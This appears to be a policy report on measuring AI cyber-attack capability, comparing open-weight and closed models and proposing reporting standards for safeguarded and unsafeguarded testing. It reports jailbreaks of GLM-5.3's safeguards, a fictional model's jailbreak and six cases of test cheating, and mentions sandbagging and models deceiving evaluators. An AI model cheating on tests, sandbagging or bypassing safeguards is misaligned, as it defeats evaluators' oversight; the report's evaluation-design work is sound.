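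UK AISI and CAISI give GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 24%, whereas CAISI had given it 21.4% earlier the same month. Neither document explains the difference, which could be due to chance. CAISI's standard error of 0.9 points is what three runs of all 41 tasks would produce if each of the 16 markers per task were an independent trial. But the markers are not independent, since a model that can't make the program crash will rarely take it over. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than 0.9 points, and a difference of 2.6 points is not very surprising.

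A difference in setup is also plausible. For the July report, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, the UK institute's software for running tests, and served a compressed version of GLM-5.2. The joint assessment does not specify its message budget or how it served that model. Its two open-weight scores match the figures Z.ai lists for the same models, 24.4% and 32.2%, after rounding. The two sets of scores may therefore share a setup or a source, which would make CAISI's earlier run the outlier, but this is only a guess. It is best to compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2's 24% from the same joint assessment, which gives Kimi K3 a lead of eight points rather than almost eleven.

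### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

To say how far one model is behind another in general, evaluators need to combine benchmarks. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students and exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

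When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The overall chart in the GLM-5.2 report draws on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and a separate fit produces the chart for hacking.

On the charts, a 400-point gap between two models means a tenfold difference in their odds of success, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 91% of the time. A model 200 points higher has odds of about 3.2 to 1 (the square root of ten) and solves it 76% of the time.

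Counting refusals as failures can shrink a closed model's measured lead on this scale. Suppose a closed model solves 60% of a set of equally difficult tasks when it doesn't refuse (odds of 1.5), and an open-weight model solves 30% (odds of about 0.43). The odds ratio is 3.5, so the closed model leads by 400 × log₁₀(3.5), or 218 points. If the closed model refuses 40% of the tasks at random and those refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to 36% and its lead to 47 points. If closed models were improving by 50 points a month (an invented rate), the open-weight model would appear to be about one month behind instead of more than four.

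The same refusal rate costs a stronger model more points.

| Success rate without refusals | With 40% of tasks refused | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 96 |
| 60% | 36% | 170 |
| 90% | 54% | 354 |

If refusals count as failures, a model that refuses 40% of tasks can score at most 60%, however capable it is. The score therefore understates a closed model's ability most when the model is very strong. Switching off the classifiers, as CAISI did, removes part of this error. The equation has no term for the remaining refusals, so they still lower the model's estimated ability.

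The scale also assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. CAISI relied on this assumption to estimate DeepSeek V4-Pro's CTF-Archive score of 32 from only some of the challenges. CAISI chose a simple equation partly because it predicts results well. But models have different strengths. GPT-5.5 is well behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and ahead of it on CTF-Archive. If all the tasks within each benchmark were equally hard, GPT-5.5 would be about 116 points behind on ExploitBench and 39 points ahead on CTF-Archive.

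That matters for Kimi K3, because its place on the hacking chart comes from ExploitBench alone, so UK AISI and CAISI give it a wider margin of error than the other models. Even that margin may be too narrow if it reflects only the small number of tasks and not the chance that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browser engines.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can fix their systems during that time, often using the closed model, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

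AISI estimated the lag by finding the closed model that performed most like each open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The table also shows results from two other evaluators. The six-month and four-month figures for CAISI come from the release dates of the models it matched.

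| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
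| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 |
| Irregular, hacking | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but less reliable | About 4 to 6 |

Three groups using different tasks got similar results for GLM-5.2, which is good evidence that it was roughly half a year or less behind closed models in hacking. The headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time.

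The range is also less precise than it sounds. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An open-weight model from June 2026 that falls between them will be rated either four or seven months behind, depending on which it resembles more. Much of the spread in AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 may be the interval between those two releases. The narrowing from "six to ten" months to "four to seven" is probably real, but one or two models could easily shift it by a couple of months.

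AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. If so, the true lag is shorter than measured. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past this. AISI does not specify which safeguards were active on the closed models. If those models refused more often, the true lag would be longer, so the two errors may partly cancel.

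The token limit on the short tasks was 2.5 million per attempt, low enough to hold back strong models considerably in AISI's other work. But when AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, the same closed models remained the closest matches. The repeated comparison is a more useful check than the size of the budget, because a low limit distorts a lag estimate only if it holds one model back more than the other.

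The open-weight models' lag was longer on the simulated network than on the short tasks. This fits an argument in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open-weight models keep up better on key benchmarks than on varied work as agents. AISI treats its network result as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasting because better scaffolds might fix poor planning quickly, while a lack of skill would take more training to fix.

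AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 soon provided a test of whether they would.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 2026, and Anthropic published its own on September 29. Anthropic's account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), quotes CAISI as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic also ran its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. According to the Spanish-language Donweb article *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

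The 1.5-percentage-point difference in success rate has a margin of error of about 4.6 points if every attempt was independent, so the test doesn't show which model is better. The true margin is wider if the 410 attempts include repeated tries at the same flaws. At least for this kind of task, the result does rule out a gap as large as the one between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, a lag of less than five months for one skill. The lag is longer on a broader measure, the cyber index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on that index. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security tasks, so it may well have caught up faster in some parts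 of hacking than in others.

Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. The reporters Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's figures for its successor, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench against 54.4% for GLM-5.3. In a separate timed test, Mythos 5 completed 181 tasks in two hours and 247 in six. GLM-5.3 completed 105 and 130 in the same times, so it did less in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two. Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, the weaker model, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

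Comparing a model with the wrong version of a closed model can mislead readers. Axios reported at the launch that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. But according to Baptista and Chen, Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. If those safeguards were active during the CyberGym test, some of GLM-5.3's lead was due to them rather than to Fable 5's underlying capability.

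The second part of Anthropic's case concerned safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, and the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. This is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse, but weaker evidence that Claude is hard to misuse, because a fair test would use the attacks most likely to work on Claude.

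### Disputes over GLM-5.3

Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if governments or customers see a free rival as dangerous. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk...* (2026) describes substantial commercial interests on both sides, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges caution and Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls for more American open models. The Next Web adds that Anthropic used to focus on intellectual property theft when it discussed open weights, and later named safety as its main worry. Sceptics can reasonably ask whether Anthropic chose its tests to show that a free rival is dangerous.

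Some of Anthropic's findings also go against its interests, since a company would not normally advertise that a free model almost equals one it restricts to vetted customers. Others can check part of the work by running GLM-5.3 on similar tasks if they have enough hardware, though only Anthropic and the organisations it admits can run Mythos Preview. CAISI, one of those organisations, reports a score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. CAISI and Z.ai may have used different setups, but the similar scores support Anthropic's claim that the two models are close in their ability to build exploits.

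Japan's AI Safety Institute provided further support in an evaluation published on October 30. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own scores show a similar increase. However, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 long attack scenarios, which is a reason not to extend the comparison with Mythos Preview from single exploits to whole attacks. The claim about Claude's safeguards most needs an outside check, because Anthropic was testing its own product.

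CAISI may also be biased, since it is an American government body that ranks Chinese models against American ones. Its GLM-5.2 study offers some reassurance, because CAISI checked its setup against Z.ai's published scores and credited the model for resisting jailbreaks.

Another objection is that benchmarks are easier than real attacks. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. They conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once given a way in. That conclusion is fair, but it still applies to many real organisations, and many small ones have nobody watching for alarms.

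In a test closer to a real attack, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, cites this as an example of how much else has to go right for an attacker, who must also get people to visit the site. But luring people to a website is an old and common trick, and finding a working flaw in a major browser used to be the harder part.

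Lambert's main criticism, made in early October and quoted at length in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), concerned harm rather than test scores. Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview. In April, prominent people had warned of disaster if such a model got into the wrong hands. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". In Lambert's view, attacks would have increased, but this would have accelerated existing risks rather than created a new kind.

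A month without reported attacks is weak evidence, though. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer, and victims may take months to notice a break-in or never learn which tools the intruder used. The Donweb article *GLM-5.3* says that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, but several could have happened by then.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including flaws in the software platform GitLab, and people called it "Black October". On October 30, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, and gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe.

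Lambert also argues that open-weight models help to balance attack and defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a technology company with its own engineers can start using a new model within days, while a hospital has to wait for its suppliers to issue a fix and then find a time to install it.

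Black October does not settle the matter, because disclosures also surge when defenders use AI to search their own code. The number of break-ins that used a flaw before a fix was available would be more informative than the number of disclosures, especially among organisations too small to have early access to the best closed models.

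## What a report should disclose: the proposed standards

Some comparisons of closed and open-weight models are uncertain because the evaluators left out details they probably had, such as how often a closed model refused. Researchers, testing organisations and government bodies have proposed voluntary standards for what to publish. One of the simplest proposals is to publish results both with and without safeguards.

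### The case for publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI made this case in March 2025. They sort models by what each model can do without safeguards and by how reliably its public version refuses dangerous requests.

| | Public version reliably refuses | Public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability without safeguards | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
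| Dangerous ability without safeguards | May be safe through a restricted API, but not as open weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

If a developer publishes only a high refusal rate, readers can't tell whether the model has dangerous capabilities that someone who stole the weights could use. A low capability score measured without safeguards is more reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the developer's safeguards would hold on a more capable successor. For an open-weight release, the model's underlying capability matters much more than its refusal rate because users can remove the refusals.

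Bowen and colleagues attach conditions to the restricted API in the lower left box. The developer has to protect the weights from theft, and it needs highly reliable safeguards before it lets customers fine-tune the model.

To try out this scheme, the researchers compared four closed models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability from WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions cover knowledge that could help with weapons but look harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. To test the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier, Llama Guard, labelled unsafe. An automatic grader then judged whether each model complied.

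| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy counts as dangerous, o1 may be suitable for a restricted API, while GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. The two models are about equally capable, so a test of ability alone would not have shown this difference. If the threshold is 80%, all four models might be safe to release, but GPT-4o's compliance rate is still a reason for concern about its successors.

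The case study illustrates the method better than it tests the models. With only 39 requests, a model that complied with five (13%) could have a true compliance rate from about 4% to 27%. GPT-4o's rate is clearly higher than the others, but the sample is too small to rank the other three. Bowen and colleagues describe the multiple-choice score as a lower bound on ability, yet they suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open-weight models because both scored below 60%. A model with a lower bound of 55% could still have a true ability above 60%. They do warn readers not to treat the numbers as definitive.

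A survey of company practice in early 2025 by Bowen and colleagues found few good examples. OpenAI had published a detailed comparison of o1 with and without safeguards. Google had reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, but let customers fine-tune the model with no restrictions on the training data. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused. Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused some tasks. Bowen and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a pre-mitigation model should at least comply with every request it can fulfil.

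### What companies would have to publish, and the objections

Bowen and colleagues recommend testing what a model can do without safeguards, whether it refuses requests with safeguards on, and whether deliberate attempts can break the safeguards. They want governments to require companies to report the results and to have access to models without safeguards. If the full results are too dangerous to publish, the company would give them to a government institute, which would write a public summary.

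At a minimum, a company would state publicly whether its model crossed each capability threshold. This minimum is weak because a model that scored 59 against a threshold of 60 would look the same as one that scored 5, and readers would have no warning that the next model was likely to cross it.

Bowen and colleagues argue that knowing both what a model can do without safeguards and how often it refuses helps people prepare for later models and for failures of the safeguards. They accept that a company may need only one good argument that a single release is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous without safeguards, its refusal rate hardly matters, and if the safeguards are reliable, its underlying ability matters less. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra support the case for having both. Its score on the screening-evasion task was slightly lower than its predecessor's, but SecureBio found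 that the refusal training of an early version had almost stopped working on that task.

A helpful-only version made for these tests is dangerous if stolen or misused. Bowen and colleagues answer that developers can restrict access to it. The added risk from theft seems modest, because a skilled thief who stole the ordinary weights could cheaply remove the refusals. The risk of misuse by the developer's own staff is probably a better reason to keep few copies.

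Critics also point out that capability tests can badly underestimate a model, which is a reason to add a safety margin to the results rather than withhold them. Bowen and colleagues concede that their proposal mainly addresses misuse by people and does little about a model that deliberately deceives its evaluators.

### STREAM

A report that publishes two scores also needs to show readers how the evaluators got them. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM, a detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. Its three lead authors independently drafted criteria, starting from an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti, then combined their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

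STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How graders scored the answers and how often they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, with a measure of uncertainty |
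| Baselines | 5 | Who the human experts were and how well they did |
| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have disproved the developer's conclusion |

A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partially satisfying it and zero otherwise. No ordinary test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives: three apply only if people graded the answers, and another three only if a model did. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20 criteria, and a test with written answers, an automatic grader and a human baseline has to meet 23.

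The information must be in the model report itself. If a developer uses a public benchmark and leaves out the human scores from the original paper, it gets no credit for them, because readers often won't look up a second paper and the developer may have changed the test. OpenAI, for example, turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

Two other requirements make it harder for a developer to slant a report after seeing the results. A developer gets full credit for explaining its score ranges only if it discloses whether it chose them before or after the test. It also has to disclose how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what they meant. If a developer allowed only two days, readers would have good reason to doubt that anyone could have stopped the release.

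### The criteria on safeguards and elicitation

Four of the 28 criteria cover most of what a reader needs to know about the configuration of the model.

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how the released model's ability differs |
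| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether the evaluators tried to bypass them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation | The prompting and sampling methods, any tools or scaffold, and any fine-tuning | Much more detail, including how they designed the prompts, the fine-tuning data, the token or time limit and the sampling settings |
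| Alternative conditions | Results under major changes, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the evaluators tried none | Clear summary statistics for each condition, or an explanation of why they tried none |

The estimate of how the versions differ can be rough. McCaslin and colleagues accept a comparison on another benchmark, a description of how the training differed, or even a brief verbal judgment, because no established method exists. A comparison on a benchmark where neither version scores near the maximum is the most convincing, because outsiders can see how large the difference is.

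On safeguards, STREAM awards half a point for little more than a list. The full point requires the report to say how much effort testers put into bypassing them. This is much more useful, because "Testers could not bypass the classifiers" means little if one person tried for an afternoon. STREAM's sample answer describes a team that spent 240 hours developing ways around the safeguards, then another 12 on a single test with a high refusal rate. A developer can leave the methods out of the report if it shares them with at least one independent body, such as a government institute.

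The half point for elicitation is too easy to get, at least for tests of agents, because a developer can receive it without reporting the token limit. The minimum should include the limit, since readers can't judge a low score without it, given how much a larger limit improved results in AISI's cyber tests.

The criterion on alternative conditions could best show how safeguards affect a score, but the example in STREAM does not vary the safeguards. It lists three results for the same final model. The model averages 47.3% in the standard setup and 52.6% with a better scaffold. In the third row, it reaches 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five answers instead of the average. Because both changed at once, readers can't tell which change produced the last 11 points. A better example would change one thing at a time and include at least one row without safeguards.

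### What a full score on STREAM leaves open

A developer could get full marks on all four of these criteria after testing only the public product. It would have to disclose that it tested the released version with every safeguard active, explain why it did not try to bypass them, describe its elicitation in detail and explain why it tried no other conditions. McCaslin and colleagues think evaluators should ideally test models both with and without safeguards, but STREAM gives credit only for describing tests, so even a worthless test can get full marks if the report describes it well.

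This is a reasonable choice for a reporting standard, because an outsider can check whether a document includes a detail much more easily than whether a test was adequate. But it means that STREAM complements the proposal by Bowen and colleagues and cannot replace it. With STREAM alone, a reader would know that the developer had not tested the model without safeguards, but not what such a test would have found.

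Adding up the points can also mislead. Suppose all criteria count equally, and a report on a multiple-choice test with a human baseline gets zero on the four criteria in the table above and full marks on the rest. It would score 16 out of 20, or 80%, even though readers would not know which safeguards were active. The separate scores on those four criteria are more useful than the total.

STREAM also covers only part of the evidence in a typical model report. McCaslin and colleagues wrote version 1 for chemical and biological benchmarks. They include some preliminary guidance on human uplift studies but warn that meeting the criteria is not enough for those studies or for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They think extending STREAM to hacking would be relatively straightforward. The criteria on safeguards and margins of error would need little change, but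 a cyber version should probably also require reports to state the token limit, the rules on internet access and the number of runs in which the model cheated.

The proposed standards include no separate criteria for open-weight models. A developer that fine-tunes its model to imitate an attacker has to describe the training, but one that doesn't can get full credit by giving a reason, even a doubtful one, such as an assumption that attackers would lack the expertise.

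McCaslin and colleagues consulted AI companies partly to avoid imposing unnecessary work, and they changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive to publish. This makes companies more likely to use STREAM, and many of its criteria take only a few sentences to meet. The consultation may also have made the standard less demanding, but a modest standard that developers follow is likely to be more useful than a strict one they ignore.

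### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

A company can meet STREAM without letting any outsider test its model. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, concerns outside evaluators. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, describes how it follows the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparent methods, and sensitive information.

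SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the public product and also requests versions without safety filters or safety training. It publishes which configurations it had for each test and says in its public report if its access was insufficient. This is close to what Bowen and colleagues want, but the developer still decides whether to provide a version without safeguards.

Some developers pay SecureBio to cover the cost of an assessment. SecureBio discloses this and refuses funding that depends on the results. Even without conditions, payment could influence an evaluator that hopes for repeat business. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer has more reason to be lenient than one with many funders, so it would be useful for evaluators to also disclose what share of their income comes from each developer.

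SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its gpt-oss review.

In addition to following AEF-1, SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, it may have seen them in training. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to do better on particular questions. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. STREAM's requirement for one sample question, with dangerous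 parts removed, is a fair compromise.

The industry has been more cautious about independence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independence and supply missing expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide whether to use them.

### Other standards and government guidance

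Staufer and colleagues (2025) propose "Audit Cards", which put a test result in context. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the cards cover limits on resources, such as computing power and access to data, and independent checks, such as peer review and audit trails. A checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues (2025) is mainly a guide to running capability tests well. Its reporting measures include registering the analysis in advance, specifying the prompting techniques and computing budget, and giving scores for comparison. It would therefore help an evaluator before a test, while STREAM is most useful for writing up the results.

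The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, has published several voluntary documents on the subject. In January 2026, it released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff and drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models. NIST has also published a report on using statistical models to analyse benchmark results.

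NIST has started to cover evidence other than benchmarks. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much AI helps people do things ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). NIST published it on November 24, 2026 and is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. This could fill an important gap, since version 1 of STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

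The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published a guide to automated evaluations in July. The guide is of limited use for comparing closed and open-weight models because it leaves out safeguard testing, agentic tasks and the interpretation of results, the subjects on which the two are hardest to compare.

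The proposed standards agree more on how to define a result. A working group at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, aims to make biological evaluations comparable. It treats a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure (NTI, 2026). The system includes the model and its prompts, settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards. By this definition, "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61%" is incomplete, because SecureBio tested several versions of that model with different safeguards.

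Evaluators should also specify which kind of user a test represents. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes tests that imitate a typical user from those that imitate a specialist or a malicious user. AISI describes the Canadian position as being open about a test's purpose and methods while keeping dangerous datasets and jailbreaks secret.

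The table brings together the main proposals and the gaps they leave.

| Subject | What the proposals call for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Bowen and colleagues: results with and without them. STREAM: which were active and how hard testers tried to bypass them. SecureBio, under AEF-1: the configurations it could test | STREAM gives full credit for testing one configuration, and evaluators can't insist on others |
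| Elicitation | STREAM: prompts, tools, scaffold, training and limits. Paskov and colleagues: prompting techniques and computing budget | STREAM sets no minimum effort |
| Independence | AEF-1: conflicts of interest and control of the analysis. Audit Cards: peer review and audit trails | STREAM does not require outside testing, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves it to companies |
| Open weights | Bowen and colleagues: analysis of what users could do with the weights. STREAM: a description of any fine-tuning | Neither proposal specifies how much training to do or which rival models to train for comparison |

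The gap on open-weight models is the most serious because a developer can't correct a mistake after release. A useful standard would require developers to test modified versions of the model and describe the attacker they had in mind.

A single template may not suit every kind of test. Participants in a discussion reported by AISI left open how flexible report templates should be, given how much evaluations vary. A short set of required entries, with room for details that matter only to some tests, would probably work better than a long form with many entries left blank.

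### A disclosure to copy

The following disclosure is for Heron 2, a fictional closed model whose developer tested it for hacking ability. It draws on the proposals above and fits on about a page.

| Entry | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, final checkpoint, identical to the public version. The helpful-only variant is the same checkpoint with extra training to remove refusals. Its score on harmless coding questions is within one point of the original's |
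| Threat | A criminal with moderate skills who wants to break into a small company's network |
| Test | 120 private tasks, with five attempts at each in every configuration |
| Threshold | 60 tasks solved at least once, in any configuration. The developer set this before testing |
| Elicitation | ReAct scaffold, command line, no internet access, up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No training on hacking tasks. Scores were still rising at the token limit |
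| Attempts to bypass safeguards | Two testers spent 80 hours in total on the public product. One jailbreak raised the result from 18 tasks to 31. The developer blocked it before release |
| Cheating | An AI model screened all 1,800 transcripts. People confirmed six cases of cheating, which count as failures |
| Outside testing | None |
| Withheld | The tasks and the jailbreak |
| Conclusion | The model reached the threshold. The developer will offer it only with classifiers on and will not release the weights |

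The results need a separate table.

| Configuration | Attempts refused or blocked | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 480 of 600 | 60 (10% ± 5) | 18 of 120 |
| Classifiers off, refusal training on | 180 of 600 | 210 (35% ± 7) | 54 of 120 |
| Helpful-only, classifiers off | 0 of 600 | 288 (48% ± 8) | 72 of 120 |

Only the helpful-only variant reached the threshold of 60 tasks. If the developer had tested just the first two configurations, it would have concluded that Heron 2 fell below the threshold. It could then have truthfully reported that the public product solved 15% of the tasks, and few readers would have suspected a problem.

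Because the table gives counts, readers can calculate other scores. With the classifiers off and refusal training on, the model succeeded in 210 of the 420 attempts it did not refuse, a refusal-corrected score of 50%. That is close to the helpful-only variant's 48%, so the refused tasks were probably about as hard as the others.

The margins of error are for 95% confidence and reflect that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the developer had treated all 600 attempts as independent, the helpful-only margin would have shrunk from 8 points to 4, overstating the result's precision.

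All this testing is affordable. AISI paid an average of $10 per run with the same token limit, so 1,800 runs would cost about $18,000. Writing the disclosure takes little extra work, since the developer needs nearly all of this information to run the tests. To fully satisfy a cyber version of STREAM, the developer would have to add a few more items, such as a sample task, a human baseline and a prediction about the next model.

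If Heron 2 were an open-weight model, the public product would matter much less, and the developer would need to add these entries.

| Entry | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Imagined attacker | A skilled group that can fine-tune a large model but could not build one |
| Modified version | Refusals removed, then training on 3,000 hacking exercises, at a computing cost of about $40,000. Solved 81 of 120 tasks |
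| Comparison | The strongest existing open-weight model, after the same training and with the same scaffold and token limit, solved 76 |
| Hosting | Uncompressed weights on the developer's own servers, at the highest reasoning setting |

With these results, the developer could truthfully claim that releasing Heron 2 would add only five tasks to what attackers can already do. But both models are well above the threshold of 60, and readers would not know that if the developer published only the difference.

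## What laws and company policies require

A developer can ignore the voluntary reporting standards without breaking any law. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two laws in force that directly affect dangerous-capability testing by the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies also have their own safety policies, which the two state laws partly turn into legal duties.

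| Rules | Must the developer test with safeguards off? | Must it disclose the configuration? | To whom? | Do open weights change the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In effect, yes | Yes | The EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most | Yes, tests must allow for what attackers could do with the weights |
| California SB 53 | Only if its own policy promises this | No, only summaries of its assessments and results | The public | No |
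| New York RAISE Act | Only if its own policy promises this | No, but the state can add requirements | The public | No |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | No sign of such a duty as of July 2025 | No sign of such a duty | Not applicable | No |

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models on the EU market. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary. Companies that don't sign it must still comply with the Act, but they can show their compliance in another way.

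The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, both to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the risk that it sandbags. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of potential misusers and the tools and scaffold that ordinary users are likely to have. This standard should rise as methods improve, so a token budget that was adequate in 2025 may be too small now.

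One weakness is that the developer writes the misuse scenarios that determine which attackers its testing has to match. A signatory could do much less testing by assuming unskilled attackers, as Meta did for Code World Model, but it would have to defend that assumption to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the European Commission.

Testing teams must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The Code does not explicitly require a developer to create a helpful-only version, but it does require the developer to give testers enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower scores. The developer therefore can't leave those refusals in place and report the result as the model's full ability.

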